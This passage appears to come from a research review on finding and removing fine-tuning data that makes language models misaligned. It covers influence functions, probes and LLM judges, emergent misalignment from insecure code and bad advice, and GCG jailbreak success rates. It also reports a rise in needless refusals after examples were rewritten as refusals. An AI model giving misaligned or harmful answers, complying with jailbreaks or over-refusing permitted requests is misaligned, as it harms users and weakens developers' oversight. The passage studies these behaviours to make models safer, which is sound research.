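The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, or math solutions with mistakes. They ranked the data, removed or kept the top of each ranking, retrained, and had a language model rate the retrained models for sycophancy and a trait they call "evil". Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the ratings substantially, and concept influence did better than the ordinary influence function on all four datasets.

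The vector filter and projection difference also did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as it did for opinions and medical advice. On the flawed mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, because the model doesn't represent a wrong sum as "evil", even if training on thousands of them makes the model more "evil". OLMo 2 was an easier case for a probe because the pairs that caused the failure contain compliance with improper requests.

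Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen2 base model on OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the data raised the model's "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest raised it to 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. These differences are tiny on that scale, and some of the benefit may come from training on much less data, which could be measured by training on a random 5%.

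### Removing a fifth of a fine-tuning dataset

*Follow the Gradient* reports the largest of these filtering experiments and introduces SimpleLoRIF, a faster way to compare gradients. SimpleLoRIF calculates gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. It ignores curvature because filtering only requires ranking the examples. Scoring all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

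The researchers first tested the method on emergent misalignment. They took two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, and collected harmful answers that each gave to questions unrelated to programming. They then checked whether the gradients of these answers were more similar to the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples than to those of 6,000 matching secure examples. The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral.

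Before the insecure-code training, the same comparison gave 0.552 and 0.431. The signal is therefore clearer only after the model has gone wrong, which limits its use as a warning. Part of the signal may also arise because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones.

To build SafeTulu, the researchers used gradients from Qwen3 0.6B to compare every Tulu 3 example with 43,469 unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. They clustered the unsafe responses, scored each training example against the nearest cluster, and removed the highest-scoring 20%. As in LESS, they divided out gradient length when computing the score.

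They fine-tuned four models on the remaining data and tested them with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three seeds.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
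| 20% removed by an LLM judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by an older gradient method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate every time, 2.7 to 15 points below random removal. The paper's headline figure of "up to 22%" is the relative reduction for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Against a different attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several turns, SafeTulu lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 points compared with the full dataset. Scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

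This is good evidence that gradient direction can be used to find examples that weaken safety, including in models other than the one used to compute the gradients. The LLM judge, which had worked on OLMo 2's preference data, helped little here. A likely reason is that Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful text for it to flag.

The filter is still crude. It removed about 40% of the examples in two safety subsets, twice its overall rate, and one of the removed examples printed in the paper is a plain refusal. The target contains only unsafe responses, so the score probably reflects dangerous topics as well as compliance. When the researchers removed 40% of the whole dataset, Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate went back up to 39.0%, perhaps because the filter was discarding too many refusals. The older gradient method subtracts similarity to safe responses but did worse in this comparison,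 so better targets alone may not solve the problem.

### A direction and a named behaviour

The rankings that worked in these experiments all depend on whether an example pushes the model toward or away from a named behaviour. The kind of measurement matters less, since the OLMo 2 probe uses activations, SafeTulu uses gradients, and the OLMo 2 judge uses only text. The judge scores both responses for toxicity and subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, so swapping the labels would reverse its ranking.

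How well these methods work depends heavily on how closely the target matches the behaviour. When Min and colleagues replaced their target set with pairs from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620, about what loss had achieved without any target. *Follow the Gradient* used the fine-tuned Qwen model to compare the code with harmful answers. Replacing Qwen's own answers with Mistral's lowered the AUC from 0.604 to 0.247. That is worse than chance, and a filter based on it would mostly remove the secure code.

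Goodfire didn't test gradient norm or loss on OLMo 2, but there is reason to expect both to do badly. At the first step of DPO, the norm doesn't depend on which response is labeled as preferred, so a ranking by norm would probably not separate pairs that reward complying with improper requests from pairs that reward refusing them, and the effects of deleting both would partly cancel out. Loss could do worse, because once DPO has made the model more compliant, the pairs that reward refusal would tend to have higher loss, and deleting them could strengthen the failure.

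Having to name the behaviour first is a limitation, because developers can't write a target for a failure they haven't noticed. Bhalla and colleagues' method partly avoids this by measuring the difference between chosen and rejected responses along every group of features at once. In OLMo 3's data, it found a cluster of requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The chosen responses tell the story in detail, while the rejected ones decline, and after DPO the model readily wrote such stories. Developers probably wouldn't have thought to test for this, but a person still had to read the cluster and decide that it was a problem.

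## Why does removing the top-ranked examples often leave a behaviour unchanged?

Goodfire made OLMo 2 much less willing to comply with harmful requests by deleting 8% of its preference pairs. Similar deletions have had little effect on most other behaviours. Rosser and Lee (*Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, 2026) studied seven behaviours that OLMo 3 picks up during supervised fine-tuning. They ranked the training examples for each behaviour and found that deleting the top-ranked ones rarely worked better than deleting examples at random.

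### Seven behaviours in a small copy of OLMo 3

The experiments started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a late part of pretraining that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. Every test needed a new model, so the training updated only a LoRA adapter. It used about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data that teaches OLMo 3 to reason before it answers.

There were seven behaviours: using bold type and other structured formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting an alternative. For each behaviour, a language model scored the answers to 100 questions about it.

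Rosser and Lee ranked the examples with a probe, an activation-based method modelled on Goodfire's, EK-FAC, and a language model judge that read every example. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. Only refusal clearly fell more than it did after random deletion, and the probe and the judge worked best for it. Deleting the examples the probe ranked highest also seemed to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed, and the model scored like an untrained one on the other behaviours too.

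The most surprising result is that deleting 10% of the data did not make the model say any less often that feelings are valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". For the habit of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also kept deleting the examples the judge chose, in stages. The behaviour declined, but no faster than when examples were deleted at random.

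The effect of bold type can be tested without ranking examples, because every bold marker can be removed from the training data. After retraining on the stripped data, the model used bold in as many answers as before. If removing every instance leaves the behaviour unchanged, removing only the top-ranked examples could not have reduced it, however they were ranked.

These experiments could miss a modest effect, because with 100 answers scored yes or no, the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 7 points. Only 49% of the copy's answers passed a basic test of usability, compared with 98% for the published model. Models that did worse on this test often showed less of the behaviours too, so some of the decline after any deletion may reflect worse answers in general. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how deletion would work on preference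 pairs.

### The same methods on planted data

To check their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. Training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment. They then used each method to select half of the data to delete.

| Method | Share of the risky examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.72% |
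| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation-based | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly work when the cause is a distinct block of bad examples. EK-FAC beat random deletion by only 1.8 points, which could be chance, because with 800 answers per model each rate near 13% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. EK-FAC also deleted more of the risky examples than the activation-based method did, yet left twice as much misalignment.

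### Four explanations and what they predict

The model may already have the behaviour before fine-tuning, which only elicits it. Many examples across the dataset may each contribute a little to the behaviour. A small group of examples may be enough to teach it, so the examples left after a deletion can still do so. Or the ranking may be wrong. Training on different parts of the data can help distinguish these possibilities.

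| Explanation | Train on unrelated data only | Train on the top-ranked examples only | Delete every relevant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already present | Behaviour appears | Behaviour appears | Behaviour stays |
| Spread over the data | Appears if those data carry it too | Little stronger than with random examples | Would mean deleting most of the data |
| Examples substitute for each other | Behaviour absent | Behaviour appears | Behaviour disappears |
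| Ranking is wrong | No prediction | No stronger than with random examples | Behaviour disappears |

More than one can hold at once, and different behaviours in the same model can have different explanations.

### Elicited or taught?

Rosser and Lee ran the first of these tests by training OLMo 3 only on coding problems, and separately only on reasoning and science problems. The model still came to present both sides and lean liberal. It also came to use bold type and validate feelings, but more weakly, and its refusals did not increase.

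Their preferred explanation is that most of these behaviours belong to an assistant persona, a bundle of habits the model has already learned from earlier text. Almost any training in answering questions then brings out the whole bundle. The model has plenty of opportunity to learn these habits during mid-training, because the text includes Tulu 3, a set of assistant conversations from which Ai2 later built some of the fine-tuning data.

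Two tests on the model before fine-tuning support this. When Rosser and Lee made its reasoning begin with "Okay," its scores moved towards the fine-tuned model's for every behaviour except refusal, and matched them for some behaviours. They also cut off the fine-tuned model's answers just before the behaviour appeared and had both models continue from there. For most behaviours, the earlier model continued in much the same way as the fine-tuned one. The exceptions were refusing and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught.

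They also repeated the experiment from a checkpoint before mid-training, with four times as much training. If mid-training supplies the persona, deletion should work better from this checkpoint, and it did somewhat, especially for validating feelings. Training on code alone also fell further short of training on the full mixture. Both results fit the elicitation explanation, though the longer training makes the comparison harder to interpret.

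The coding examples might themselves teach the behaviours weakly, which is harder to rule out. Rosser and Lee acknowledge this possibility. Removing the bold markers doesn't exclude it, because a neatly organised answer without bold type might still encourage formatting.

Refusal seems to be taught by identifiable examples. Deleting the top-ranked examples reduced it, and coding data did not produce it. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of examples, as ranked by either the judge or the probe, to the coding data, refusals returned to a higher level than in the model that had lost only the top 10%. The deletions that worked on OLMo 2's preference data and in *Follow the Gradient* also concerned compliance with harmful requests, so they may be weak evidence about other values.

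The model's tendency to validate feelings remains unexplained. The continuation test suggests that fine-tuning taught it, but no ranking found examples whose removal reduced it. A simple next test would be to delete every example that contains the word "feeling", about 300 of the 25,000. If the tendency weakened, the rankings had missed examples that taught it.

The judge's rankings may well have been poor for some behaviours. Its instructions were to ignore the topic and look for signs such as deference, hedging and a failure to question the user's assumptions. Those are sensible signs of misconduct, but they have little to do with bold type or sympathy. The judge's perfect score on the planted data therefore doesn't show that its other rankings were good.

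### When 5% of the data is enough

A correct ranking can also fail a deletion test. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC and trained twelve models for each filtering experiment, varying the adapter's starting parameters and the data order.

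Deleting a random 20% of the examples hardly changed the misalignment rate. Deleting the most influential 20% lowered it only to about 40%. Deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, even though those examples were bad advice too. The remaining examples were more influential on average, and the weak ones had apparently been diluting their effect.

Training models separately on different parts of the ranking showed that the scores contained real information about the examples, only a little of which the deletion test had revealed. Models trained on the tenth of the data ranked most influential had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than models trained on a random tenth, while those trained on the tenth ranked least influential had a rate about 20 points lower. Between these extremes, misalignment mostly fell as estimated influence fell.

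Removing the top-ranked examples often leaves the behaviour unchanged because a small fraction of the examples is enough to produce it. A random 5%, or about 300 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as the full set. Deleting the top 20% still leaves 4,700 examples of bad advice, many times more than enough. Shapley values would divide the credit among all of them, even though no single example is necessary.

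Examples of the same kind can substitute for one another, and so can less similar ones. Sindlinger and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers removed a rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from the training text. The models still learned it from related constructions. Similarly, if preference pairs in which the chosen response gives in to the user were deleted, a model could still learn to give in from pairs that reward flattery or confident answers.

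Dataset size also matters. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on more than ten thousand texts and found that deleting a small, highly ranked subset only marginally changed how well the model predicted new text.

Paulo and colleagues tried two predictors that take less compute, an example's loss and its length, but neither predicted much. They also had a language model rate each piece of advice on qualities such as how wrong and how overconfident it was. Both qualities correlated moderately with influence, but choosing data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. No one yet knows why some bad advice has a stronger effect than the rest.

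### OLMo 3's values as an average

If every example pushes a value slightly in the same direction, the useful quantity is the dataset's average push. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* by Sun, Conmy and Engels tests how well such an average predicts what a model will learn.

They used the 43,960 conflict questions from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' stress tests, grouped into 265 values. A judge decided which of two values each answer favoured. They then gave every value v a score s_v, chosen so that value i beats value j with probability σ(s_i − s_j), as in a reward model. The resulting ranking is an imperfect guide to behaviour. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (2026) reports that a measure built from the same questions predicted behaviour on other questions only some of the time.

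OLMo 3's ranking changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO, less during the earlier fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model on tasks whose results could be checked. Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened safety-related values and that DPO weakened them again. This is consistent with the loss of refusals that Bhalla and colleagues found.

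To predict these changes without training, they represented each example d by a vector u_d. For a DPO pair, it was one of the following:

- the direction in which the pair's loss pushes the model's activations, calculated from the gradient
- the activations on the chosen response minus those on the rejected one
- the same difference between text embeddings, which come from a separate model

They also made a vector for each value from sample answers that favour or oppose it. The predicted change in the value is the average inner product over the dataset D:

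(1/|D|) Σ ⟨u_d, value vector⟩.

Because the inner product is linear, the prediction equals the inner product of the value vector with the average of all the u_d. Two datasets with the same average therefore get the same prediction, even if their pairs differ.

For OLMo 3's DPO stage, predictions from activation differences had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. Across the other models and datasets tested, activations tended to work better for DPO and text embeddings for supervised fine-tuning. On a dataset of buggy code, the embeddings did not predict a decline in some safety values, while the activations predicted it moderately well.

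The 0.741 is less impressive because the 265 values don't move independently. For many safety-related values, the sample answer that most favours the value is a refusal, so a model that refuses less scores lower on all of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the change during DPO came from fewer refusals, and that their method was probably detecting this single factor. They also wrote a second set of questions that shouldn't lead to refusals, and the values still moved partly together.

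Calculating the average from only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions. The paper takes this as a sign that the values are spread through the data. The result does rule out an effect that depends on a handful of pairs, since a 1% sample would usually miss them. But a value can be predictable from a small sample and still come from a minority of the data. A 1% sample of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs contains 2,600 pairs. If only one pair in twenty affected refusals, the sample would still include about 130 of them, enough for a fair estimate of the average.

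### Removing the opposing half

Sun and colleagues also split two datasets in half by the direction of each example. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 on the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, made it safer than fine-tuning on the full dataset. DPO on the less safe half of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons made the model less safe than DPO on the full set. These halves had larger effects than the full datasets because they left out the examples that pushed the model in the opposite direction. When they trained on the opposing half instead, the values changed less and the predictions got worse.

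Deleting the top-ranked examples can change a model's value even if that value depends on the average effect of all the examples. The size of the change depends on how much the examples differ. Suppose that the examples' effects on a value follow a normal distribution and that a developer can rank them perfectly. Deleting the top 10% lowers the average effect of the remaining examples by 0.195 standard deviations, and deleting the top 25% lowers it by 0.424. Random deletion leaves the average unchanged.

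| Average push, in standard deviations | Examples that push the value up | Average left after deleting the top 10% | After deleting the top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 2.5% | −112% |

In the first dataset, almost every example pushes the same way, so deleting the top examples from even a perfect ranking does little more than deleting examples at random. In the second, the examples nearly cancel out, so deleting the top tenth removes almost the whole effect, and deleting the top quarter reverses it. An imperfect ranking removes less, in proportion to how well its scores correlate with the true pushes. At a correlation of 0.3, deleting the top 10% of the second dataset still leaves 71% of the average push.

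Refusal in preference data probably resembles the second dataset, since some pairs reward refusing and others reward complying. That could explain why deletion worked for OLMo 2. The habits of a typical assistant are more like the first dataset, because nearly every example displays them. There may be no small set of pairs responsible for those habits for even an accurate score to find. The score will still rank some pair first, and that pair may look like a convincing cause on inspection.

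The average gradient doesn't fully explain how a model's values change either. Sun and colleagues ran DPO on 16,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The two runs started with equal and opposite gradients, but the swapped labels, which pushed towards refusal, changed the model's values more, and more predictably. The SFT model already leaned towards safety, and moving it further in that direction was apparently easier than reversing it.

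The average difference between chosen and rejected responses can even predict the wrong direction. In Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the chosen response is usually safer, so the average points towards safety, but OLMo 3 became less safe after training on these comparisons. Sun and colleagues think this happened because many chosen responses were still much less safe than what the model would have written itself.

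### Rewriting instead of removing

Deleting an example takes away only what its response taught. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, kept the prompts of influential examples and gave them new responses. In terms of the influence I, deletion changes the target in proportion to −I(d), while rewriting changes it in proportion to

I(d′) − I(d),

where d′ has the same prompt as d and a new response. If the original response has an influence of 0.1 on refusals and a refusal would have an influence of 2, deletion changes the total by −0.1 and rewriting by +1.9. A prompt can therefore be a good place to teach a behaviour even if its original response taught the model almost nothing about it.

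The main experiments concern abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, then changed 1,600 examples (2.5%) from the top or bottom of each ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with statements that the question can't be answered worked much better. OLMo 2 7B originally abstained on 47% of the unanswerable questions. It abstained on 50% after random examples were rewritten, 60% after rewriting those ranked most favourable to abstention, and 63% after rewriting those ranked least favourable.

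Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with refusals of harmful requests. In the table, a higher score is safer, and "promoting" and "opposing" describe the estimated influence of the original responses.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Examples chosen | WildJailbreak, harmful requests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.2 | 84.1 |
| Deleted | Most promoting | 78.4 | 82.5 |
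| Deleted | Most opposing | 78.4 | 82.5 |
| Deleted | Random | 76.3 | 80.6 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Most promoting | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Most opposing | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Random | 79.5 | 84.4 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Most promoting | 33.4 | 41.6 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Most opposing | 47.1 | 58.4 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Random | 34.6 | 63.1 |

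Deleting examples from opposite ends of the ranking gave identical scores on these two tests. Rewriting examples had far larger effects, but the ranking does not account for all of the difference. Rewriting random examples as compliance did as much damage on WildJailbreak as rewriting the most promoting ones. The new responses were stock phrases, such as a statement of being fully ready to comply, and 1,600 of them have a strong effect on training whichever examples they replace. The gains from rewriting the most promoting examples as refusals came with more needless refusals, and the score on XSTest, which checks for them, fell from 51.6 to 25.2.

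Rewriting therefore shows which prompts are good places to teach a behaviour, which may be all a developer wants to know when repairing a model. Unlike deletion, it doesn't test which examples gave the model its present behaviour. In preference data, the closest equivalent to rewriting is swapping a pair's labels, which also worked better than deletion for OLMo 2.

Luo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which examples to rewrite, including influence, gradient norm, loss and a probe for unanswerable questions. They tested these methods on abstention in OLMo 2 1B. Choosing by influence had the largest lasting effects, while the effects of most other methods were much closer to those of random choice. Rewriting the examples chosen by the probe worked well when the new responses encouraged answering, but poorly when they encouraged abstention, probably because many of the original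 responses were already abstentions.

When the new responses encouraged abstention, ranking examples by the absolute value of their influence worked about as well as ranking them by signed influence. This makes sense because the new response determines the direction of the change.
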